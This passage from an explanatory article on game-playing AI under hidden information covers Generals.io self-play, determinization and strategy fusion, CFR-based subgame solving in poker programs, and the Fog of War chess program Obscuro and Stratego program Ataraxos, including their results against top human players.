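Straka and colleagues suggest two reasons for the average's lead over the latest weights. Averaging smooths out the abrupt changes that single updates make, and may also retain answers to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. But the games were all between the average and the latest weights, so the results can't separate the two reasons. If the average does retain old answers, it should have a larger lead against old checkpoints and be harder to exploit.

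Straka and colleagues also tested reward shaping again on a smaller board, with four shaped runs and four unshaped ones. The shaped runs led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48 hours. By then two of the four pairs were even, while the shaped run was still far ahead in the other two. The final program trained on roughly ten times as much data as these runs, and the researchers expect the advantage to keep shrinking. Shaping therefore seems to save computing power rather than raise the level a program can eventually reach, although no experiment has continued the comparison that far.

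### A hidden base in the network's attention

The 2026 network is a transformer, which compares the parts of its input using components called *attention heads*. Straka and colleagues looked at where on the map each of the 56 heads directs the critic's attention, and found one that follows the enemy general through the fog.

At the start of a game, this head's attention forms a broad band at a distance from the program's own base, which fits the rule that generals start at least 17 steps apart. After first contact with the enemy, the attention narrows to a few candidate areas. It can narrow further even when nothing new comes into view, perhaps because an enemy based nearby would already have attacked.

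To measure this, they divided the map into 64 patches and recorded the head's strongest point of attention on every turn of 2,048 self-play games:

| Phase of the game | On the general's patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The network never received the general's position as a training target, so it learned to estimate the position only because doing so helped it predict and win games. The measurements don't prove that the policy relies on this head. One could test this by switching the head off and seeing whether play gets worse. The measurements also come only from games between copies of the network. The rules for placing generals don't depend on the opponent, but what an enemy sighting implies about the general's position depends on how the enemy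 tends to expand. The network learned those habits from its own play, so its estimates may be less accurate against other opponents.

### What a ladder record leaves untested

A ladder shows how a program does against the people who happen to play there. An exploiter found the ring attack against KataGo even though KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary games. Straka and colleagues did not train an exploiter in any of their listed experiments on Average Joe, so its exploitability is unknown. Plain self-play can produce an exploitable style in this game, as zero v3's habit of attacking recklessly shows.

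Some human opponents had a chance to adapt to the program. Mithraaaa played the same fixed version 256 times, and both top players knew they were facing a program. If the regulars had found a reliable weakness, the program's lead should have shrunk, but it was larger in the last three weekly standings than in any of the first seven. However, humans have only half a second per turn, which leaves little time to carry out an unfamiliar plan. The pace also favours a program that can watch the whole board at once, so part of its advantage may be speed rather than better judgement. Other programs don't have these human limits, and Straka reports that the agent has since slipped to second on the ladder.

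Training an exploiter would be practical. The ring attack on KataGo took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The same share here would be about 94 hours on one graphics processor, or about a day on the four that trained the program. The exploiter would have to play under the same fog, because one that saw the whole map could win without finding any weakness in the program. Its critic could still receive the full game state during training.

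## Planning a move when information is hidden

Average Joe picks each Generals.io move with a single pass through its network. Chess and Go programs also look ahead before they move, which makes them much stronger. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that no program had become superhuman at Go without this kind of search.

Search like AlphaZero's starts from the current position, which a player doesn't know when information is hidden. It also needs a single value for each position it reaches, and the bluffing game showed that hidden information can leave a position without one.

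### Guessing the hidden state

The simplest workaround is to run a chess-style search on guessed states. The program samples many states that fit what it has observed, searches each as if both players could see everything, and plays the move with the best average result. Schmid and colleagues call this *determinization*.

A small invented game shows how planning can go wrong when information is hidden. An enemy flag is in one of two castles, with equal probability. Capturing it is worth 1 point, and attacking the wrong castle ends the game with nothing. The player can march to a fork in the road and choose a castle there, give up 0.1 points to send a scout who finds the flag before the attack, or accept a truce worth 0.7 points.

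| Move | Search result if the flag is on the left | Search result if it is on the right | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to the fork | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Send a scout first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accept the truce | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each guess fixes the location of the flag, so in each search the player reaches the fork and attacks the correct castle. At the fork, the real player still doesn't know where the flag is, and chooses correctly half the time. Researchers call this error *strategy fusion*, because the search combines two plans, "go left" and "go right", that the player has no way to choose between. Using more guesses doesn't help, because every search assumes the player knows the flag's location. For the same reason, the method never sends the scout.

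The method also plans as if the opponent could see the player's card. In the bluffing game, an opponent who could see the jack would always call, so the method never bluffs. When it plays the other seat, it always calls if its guesses treat the king and the jack as equally likely after a bet, because calling averages 0 and folding loses 1. The result is the predictable player whose exploitability was 0.25.

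Guessing is accurate when the player learns the hidden facts before having to act on them. If the flag were visible from the fork, marching there would be worth 1. Guessing also does little harm when the same plan is best in nearly every possible state.

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the method has often worked well in practice. In the board game Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive whose location they see only on certain turns. The best player of this game before their program, Student of Games, was PimBot, which combined guessing with handmade rules. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot while using 400 simulations per search to PimBot's 10 million. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, as one would expect if more computation couldn't remove its main error.

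### Solving for every hand at once

A sound search has to respect what each player can and can't tell apart. Poker programs do this with *subgame solving*. They treat the rest of the hand as a smaller game of its own and look for its equilibrium, including the right amount of bluffing. ReBeL, the 2020 program by Brown and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Describe the situation by the public cards and bets, together with the probability of every hand that each player might hold.
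2. Build a tree of the next few actions that covers all these hands. Wherever a player can't tell two states apart, that player must use the same probabilities in both, which rules out strategy fusion.
3. Give both players a starting policy. At the edge of the tree, a network estimates what each hand is worth, given the hand probabilities that the policies lead to there.
4. Improve both policies, recalculate the values at the edge, and repeat many times.
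5. Act, update the hand probabilities, and start again from the new situation.

The fourth step usually uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). For every action $a$, the solver keeps a running total $R(a)$ of how much better that action would have done than the policy did. This total is the action's *regret*. The next policy is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The policies keep changing from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium.

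The one-move search that failed in rock-paper-scissors with doubled scissors works if the description of a situation includes the probability of each of the first player's choices. Each mixture of choices has a single value, whereas the situation after any one choice does not. The equilibrium mixture is worth 0 to the first player and every other mixture is worth less, so a search that compares these values finds the equilibrium.

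ReBeL's network learns these values by self-play. After solving a subgame, the program stores the solution as a training example, moves to a situation at the edge of the tree and solves a new subgame from there. Self-play matters because it supplies realistic hand probabilities. In a shortened form of Texas hold'em, a network trained on randomly generated probabilities learned nothing useful. In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

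Against an unfamiliar opponent, the program no longer has the exact hand probabilities. Suppose it computes that the first player should choose rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%, and then assumes the opponent plays exactly this way. Its best reply is a fixed choice, such as always playing paper, and an opponent who knows the method can play scissors and win two points every time.

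Brown and colleagues solve this by stopping the solver at a random round and assuming that both players follow that round's policies. The program may then play pure paper in one game and pure rock in another, but over many games its proportions are close to equilibrium, whoever the opponent is. They proved this assuming that the value network is accurate.

Student of Games, from 2021, uses a different safeguard, introduced by earlier poker programs. Before the subgame starts, the opponent may decline to play on and instead collect the value that the previous solution assigned to their hand. If the new policy gave some hand more than that, an opponent holding it would play on and profit, so the solver looks for a policy that gives no hand more than its previous value. This method requires knowing how the program itself has played, but not how the opponent has.

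Student of Games also extends its search tree gradually towards promising moves, as AlphaZero does, and runs CFR on the part already built. The same algorithm played chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard. It beat the poker program Slumbot by about 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but at one setting it won only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden.

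### Why the cost explodes outside poker

In two-player hold'em, a player can hold any of 1,326 hands, and there are about 1.6 million possible deals to the two players. The bets are public, so both players can write down the same list of possible deals, and each knows that the other can. Game theorists call such shared knowledge *common knowledge*.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, so they often can't see the opponent's moves, and their lists of possible positions differ. Suppose White can't tell position A from position B. If B is the real position, Black can't tell it from C, and in C White couldn't tell it from D. White knows that neither C nor D is the real position. But White's best move depends on what Black would do in B, which depends on how Black expects White to play in C, where White would have to allow for D. A fully sound solver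 therefore needs all four positions and every other position connected to them by links of this kind.

These chains can be long. Zhang and Sandholm found a chain of nine links between two positions that each arise after only two moves per side. Black has advanced two pawns in one position, while in the other Black's queen is attacking on the far side of the board. They also describe positions with locked pawns in which each player can arrange the pieces behind the pawns in about 2 billion ways, so the full set contains at least $4\times10^{18}$ positions.

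Planning is even harder in Stratego because the pieces can be hidden in so many arrangements. ReBeL's network takes a separate input for the probability of every possible hand, so nobody could run it on a game with that many. Perolat and colleagues instead built DeepNash to play without search.

### Searching through the fog: Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, first described in 2025, plays Fog of War chess by solving only the most relevant part of this enormous game. Zhang and Sandholm presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. For each move, the program goes through these steps:

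1. Update a list of every position that fits its observations. The list averaged about 17,000 positions in a sample of 1,000 games, and is usually below a million.
2. Take the useful part of the search tree from the previous move. If it covers fewer than 256 of the positions on the list, add others at random.
3. Drop remote positions, as described below.
4. Solve the tree for both players' mixed strategies with a fast version of CFR. At the same time, extend it along lines that the current strategies make likely.
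5. When time runs out, choose a move from the solution, with limited randomness.

The third step breaks the long chains. Obscuro keeps a position only if, given what it has observed, the opponent might think that position is the real one. If Obscuro is White in the earlier example, it keeps A, B and C and drops D. It still searches C, which its observations rule out, because Black's uncertainty about C allows White to bluff. Some older programs for hidden-information chess assumed that the opponent saw everything, and under that assumption bluffing is pointless.

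Dropping D can make the solution wrong. Zhang and Sandholm had already found a game in which an earlier form of this shortcut made the player's strategy worse. They argue that the shortcut usually helps in practice, partly because the strategy it replaces comes from a shallow search on the previous move and is seldom good. Their 2021 program also kept its own play in positions like C fixed. Obscuro recalculates that play, and scored 58.0% over 1,000 games against a version of itself that didn't.

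Randomness matters more in Fog of War chess than in many other games. The game has no cards or dice, so the only hidden information is the players' moves. If Obscuro never randomised, an opponent who knew its policy could work out its moves and therefore the position of every piece, while Obscuro still could not see the whole board. In other games, knowing an opponent's policy does not usually reveal the full state.

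Even so, Obscuro limits its randomness, because the solver is still adjusting its solution when time runs out and some low-probability moves are errors. It chooses among at most three moves, and a less likely move qualifies only if it stayed in the solution throughout the second half of the search. If the solution can't guarantee a result at least as good as the program's estimate before the move, Obscuro always plays the most likely move.

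With these limits, Obscuro scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without them. This shows that the limits improve ordinary play, but it is weak evidence about whether they make the program easier to exploit, because the other version wasn't trying to predict its moves.

### Position values from an open-chess engine

Obscuro takes its position values from Stockfish 14, a fixed engine built for ordinary chess, which rates each new position at the edge of the search tree as if both players could see the whole board. Obscuro has no training phase. It became superhuman by combining an existing engine with a better search, so its success isn't evidence that self-play can master fog of war chess.

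Using these values also brings back a form of strategy fusion. The solver handles hidden information properly inside the tree, but the values at the tree's edge assume that nothing is hidden from then on. In the castle game, a tree that ended at the fork would still value marching there at 1. Searching further moves this error later in the game, where it probably matters less. With five seconds a move, Obscuro's tree held about a million nodes and reached about 11 plies ahead on average.

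Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's ratings with a simple formula that counts material and the number of squares each side can see. The full program scored 81.9% against this version, so Stockfish contributes a lot. But the simple version still scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against their 2021 program, previously the strongest, so the new search also accounts for a large part of the improvement.

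Stockfish can supply the values because Fog of War chess is close to ordinary chess. Generals.io has no comparable engine, so Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the values by reinforcement learning in games like that. The program would then depend on its training opponents again.

### Obscuro's results

The full program scored 85.1% against the 2021 program over 1,000 games, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It then played people rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com, and won 97 of 100 completed games. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games for reasons such as disconnections or an opponent losing on purpose.

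Obscuro played 20 games against the player who ranked first on the site in August 2024, and won 16 to 4. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Evenly matched players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 1% of the time. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor, and each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

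A few losses are weaker evidence of bad play in Fog of War chess than in ordinary chess. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves because one side didn't guard its king against a queen it couldn't see. Zhang and Sandholm think both sides probably played well in most of these games. Guarding against the queen every time would give up too much elsewhere, so a strong player sometimes takes the risk and loses.

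All of these tests were matches. None of the reported experiments trained an exploiter against Obscuro, so its exploitability is unknown.

### Learning to guess the hidden pieces: Ataraxos

Obscuro has to list every possible position, which is impossible in Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a neural network that generates likely positions. The resulting program, Ataraxos, is the first to beat the best human players at Stratego. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

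Ataraxos first trained by plain self-play for about 163 million games. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Training began with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reduced both over time. Weakening the pull too quickly brought fast early gains, but the policy then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

Sokota and colleagues then trained a *belief network* on games between copies of the finished player. The network receives what one player can see, such as which pieces have moved, chased or retreated, and predicts the hidden pieces one at a time. Its training targets are the true identities of those pieces, which are available from the simulator.

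During a real game, Ataraxos uses both networks to search:

1. The belief network generates complete guesses of the opponent's hidden pieces, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. For each guess and each legal move, the program plays the move and then continues for another 39 moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. The move network estimates the winner from the positions reached, and the program averages these estimates for each move.
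4. The program shifts its usual move probabilities towards the moves that did best, and draws a move at random from the result.

Like PimBot, Ataraxos guesses the hidden state, but in its simulated games each player acts only on what that player could see. At the fork in the castle game, the simulated player would have to choose a castle without knowing where the flag was, so marching there would correctly average 0.5. The simulated opponent can also fall for a bluff.

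The fourth step is one more update of the kind used in training, applied to a single position:

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\;\propto\;\left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here $\hat q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\pi_\theta$ is the move network's policy. The reference $\rho$ picks one of the movable pieces at random and then one of its moves. The pull towards the reference has strength $\alpha=0.002$, and the pull towards the network's policy has strength $\beta=0.02$. If the network and the reference rate two moves as equally likely, and one averages 0.02 higher in the simulated games, it becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. This is the magnetic mirror descent update with a step size of $1/\beta=50$. Such a large step is safer here than in training because it can't change how the network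 plays in other positions.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy would not change, so he could look for weaknesses in one game and exploit them in the next. He also earned extra money for every win or draw. If both players had been equally likely to win each decisive game, a record of 15–1 or better would occur about once in 3,900 matches. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

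### Its cost beside DeepNash's

DeepNash needed far more computing power than Ataraxos:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Training hardware | 1,024 of Google's AI chip nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
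| Search during play | None | 1,000 simulated continuations per move |

The cost estimates come from Sokota and colleagues, who relied on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long DeepNash trained. Even if that figure were wrong by a factor of two, Ataraxos would have cost less than a hundredth as much as DeepNash. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator on the GPU, but judging by the number of games and training examples, Ataraxos also learned more from each game.

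Sokota and colleagues also question how strong DeepNash was. It won 42 of 50 games on the site Gravon, but most serious players had left the site by 2022, and its opponents there didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the top players who faced it won, including Niemeijer. DeepNash has never played the program from Sokota's team. When the team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

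Most of Ataraxos's strength comes from its self-play network, which was strong enough without search to win 50-game matches against three of the world's top four players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Adding search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, which corresponds to a score of about 67% against the version without search.

### When the opponent isn't a copy

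The belief network learned from copies, so its predictions depend on how copies arrange and move their pieces. If a human hides the flag in an unusual place, or advances weak pieces that a copy would hold back, the network may misjudge the human's hidden pieces. The second half of the search has the same problem, because the move network plays the opponent's side in the simulated games. As Sokota and colleagues point out, the resulting values are roughly those for a game against a copy, whoever the real opponent is.

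They took two precautions. While training the belief network, they switched off a random fifth of its internal signals at each step, a standard technique called *dropout*, to help it cope with positions that copies rarely produce. They also kept the search's policy close to the move network's with the pull $\beta$. Tests with parts of the search removed or changed show how much each part matters:

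| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Guesses based on random play instead of the belief network | 2148 |
| No pull towards the move network | 1733 |

Without the pull, search made the program much worse than the plain network, against which it would score only about 11%. Sokota and colleagues explain that this search overfits to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. In effect, it looks for the move that best exploits a copy of the program, then plays that move against a different opponent.

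The belief network matters less. Search still gained 53 Elo points over no search when it assumed that the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random, compared with 123 for the full version. Poor guesses about an unfamiliar opponent might remove much of the benefit of search without making the program weaker than it would be with no search. But these ratings come from games between programs, and a belief network that is confident and wrong could do more damage than the random assumption.

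The most direct evidence about players who aren't copies comes from Barrage. In 50 games against Niemeijer, the network without search won 26, drew 3 and lost 21, a score of 55%. The version with search then played him 50 times, winning 31, drawing 5 and losing 14, a score of 67%. The search used a belief network trained on copies, yet it seems to have helped against a human who had already practised against nearly the same player. The 12-point gap is only a little larger than its standard error of about ten points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Sokota and colleagues also report record scores for two to five players in Hanabi, but those teams consisted of copies, so the scores don't show how the search would work with an unfamiliar partner.

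Obscuro's list of possible positions follows from the rules and its own observations, so an opponent's unusual style can't remove the real position from it. When Obscuro adds positions at random, each is equally likely to be chosen, however strange it looks. This wastes some effort on positions that no sensible opponent would reach. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that sampling from a model of how opponents behave would make the search stronger, but Obscuro would then depend on that model much as Ataraxos depends on its belief network.

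A tester could check how well Ataraxos's guesses fit a human, because the team has released its code and an online archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, holds all 20 games of the match. The tester could measure the probability that the belief network gave to Niemeijer's real pieces at each move and compare it with the same figure for games between copies. If the two were close, the copies would have been a good enough guide to this opponent. If Niemeijer's pieces were much harder to predict, the program would have won despite its poor guesses, and a player who learned where they go wrong might do better than he did.
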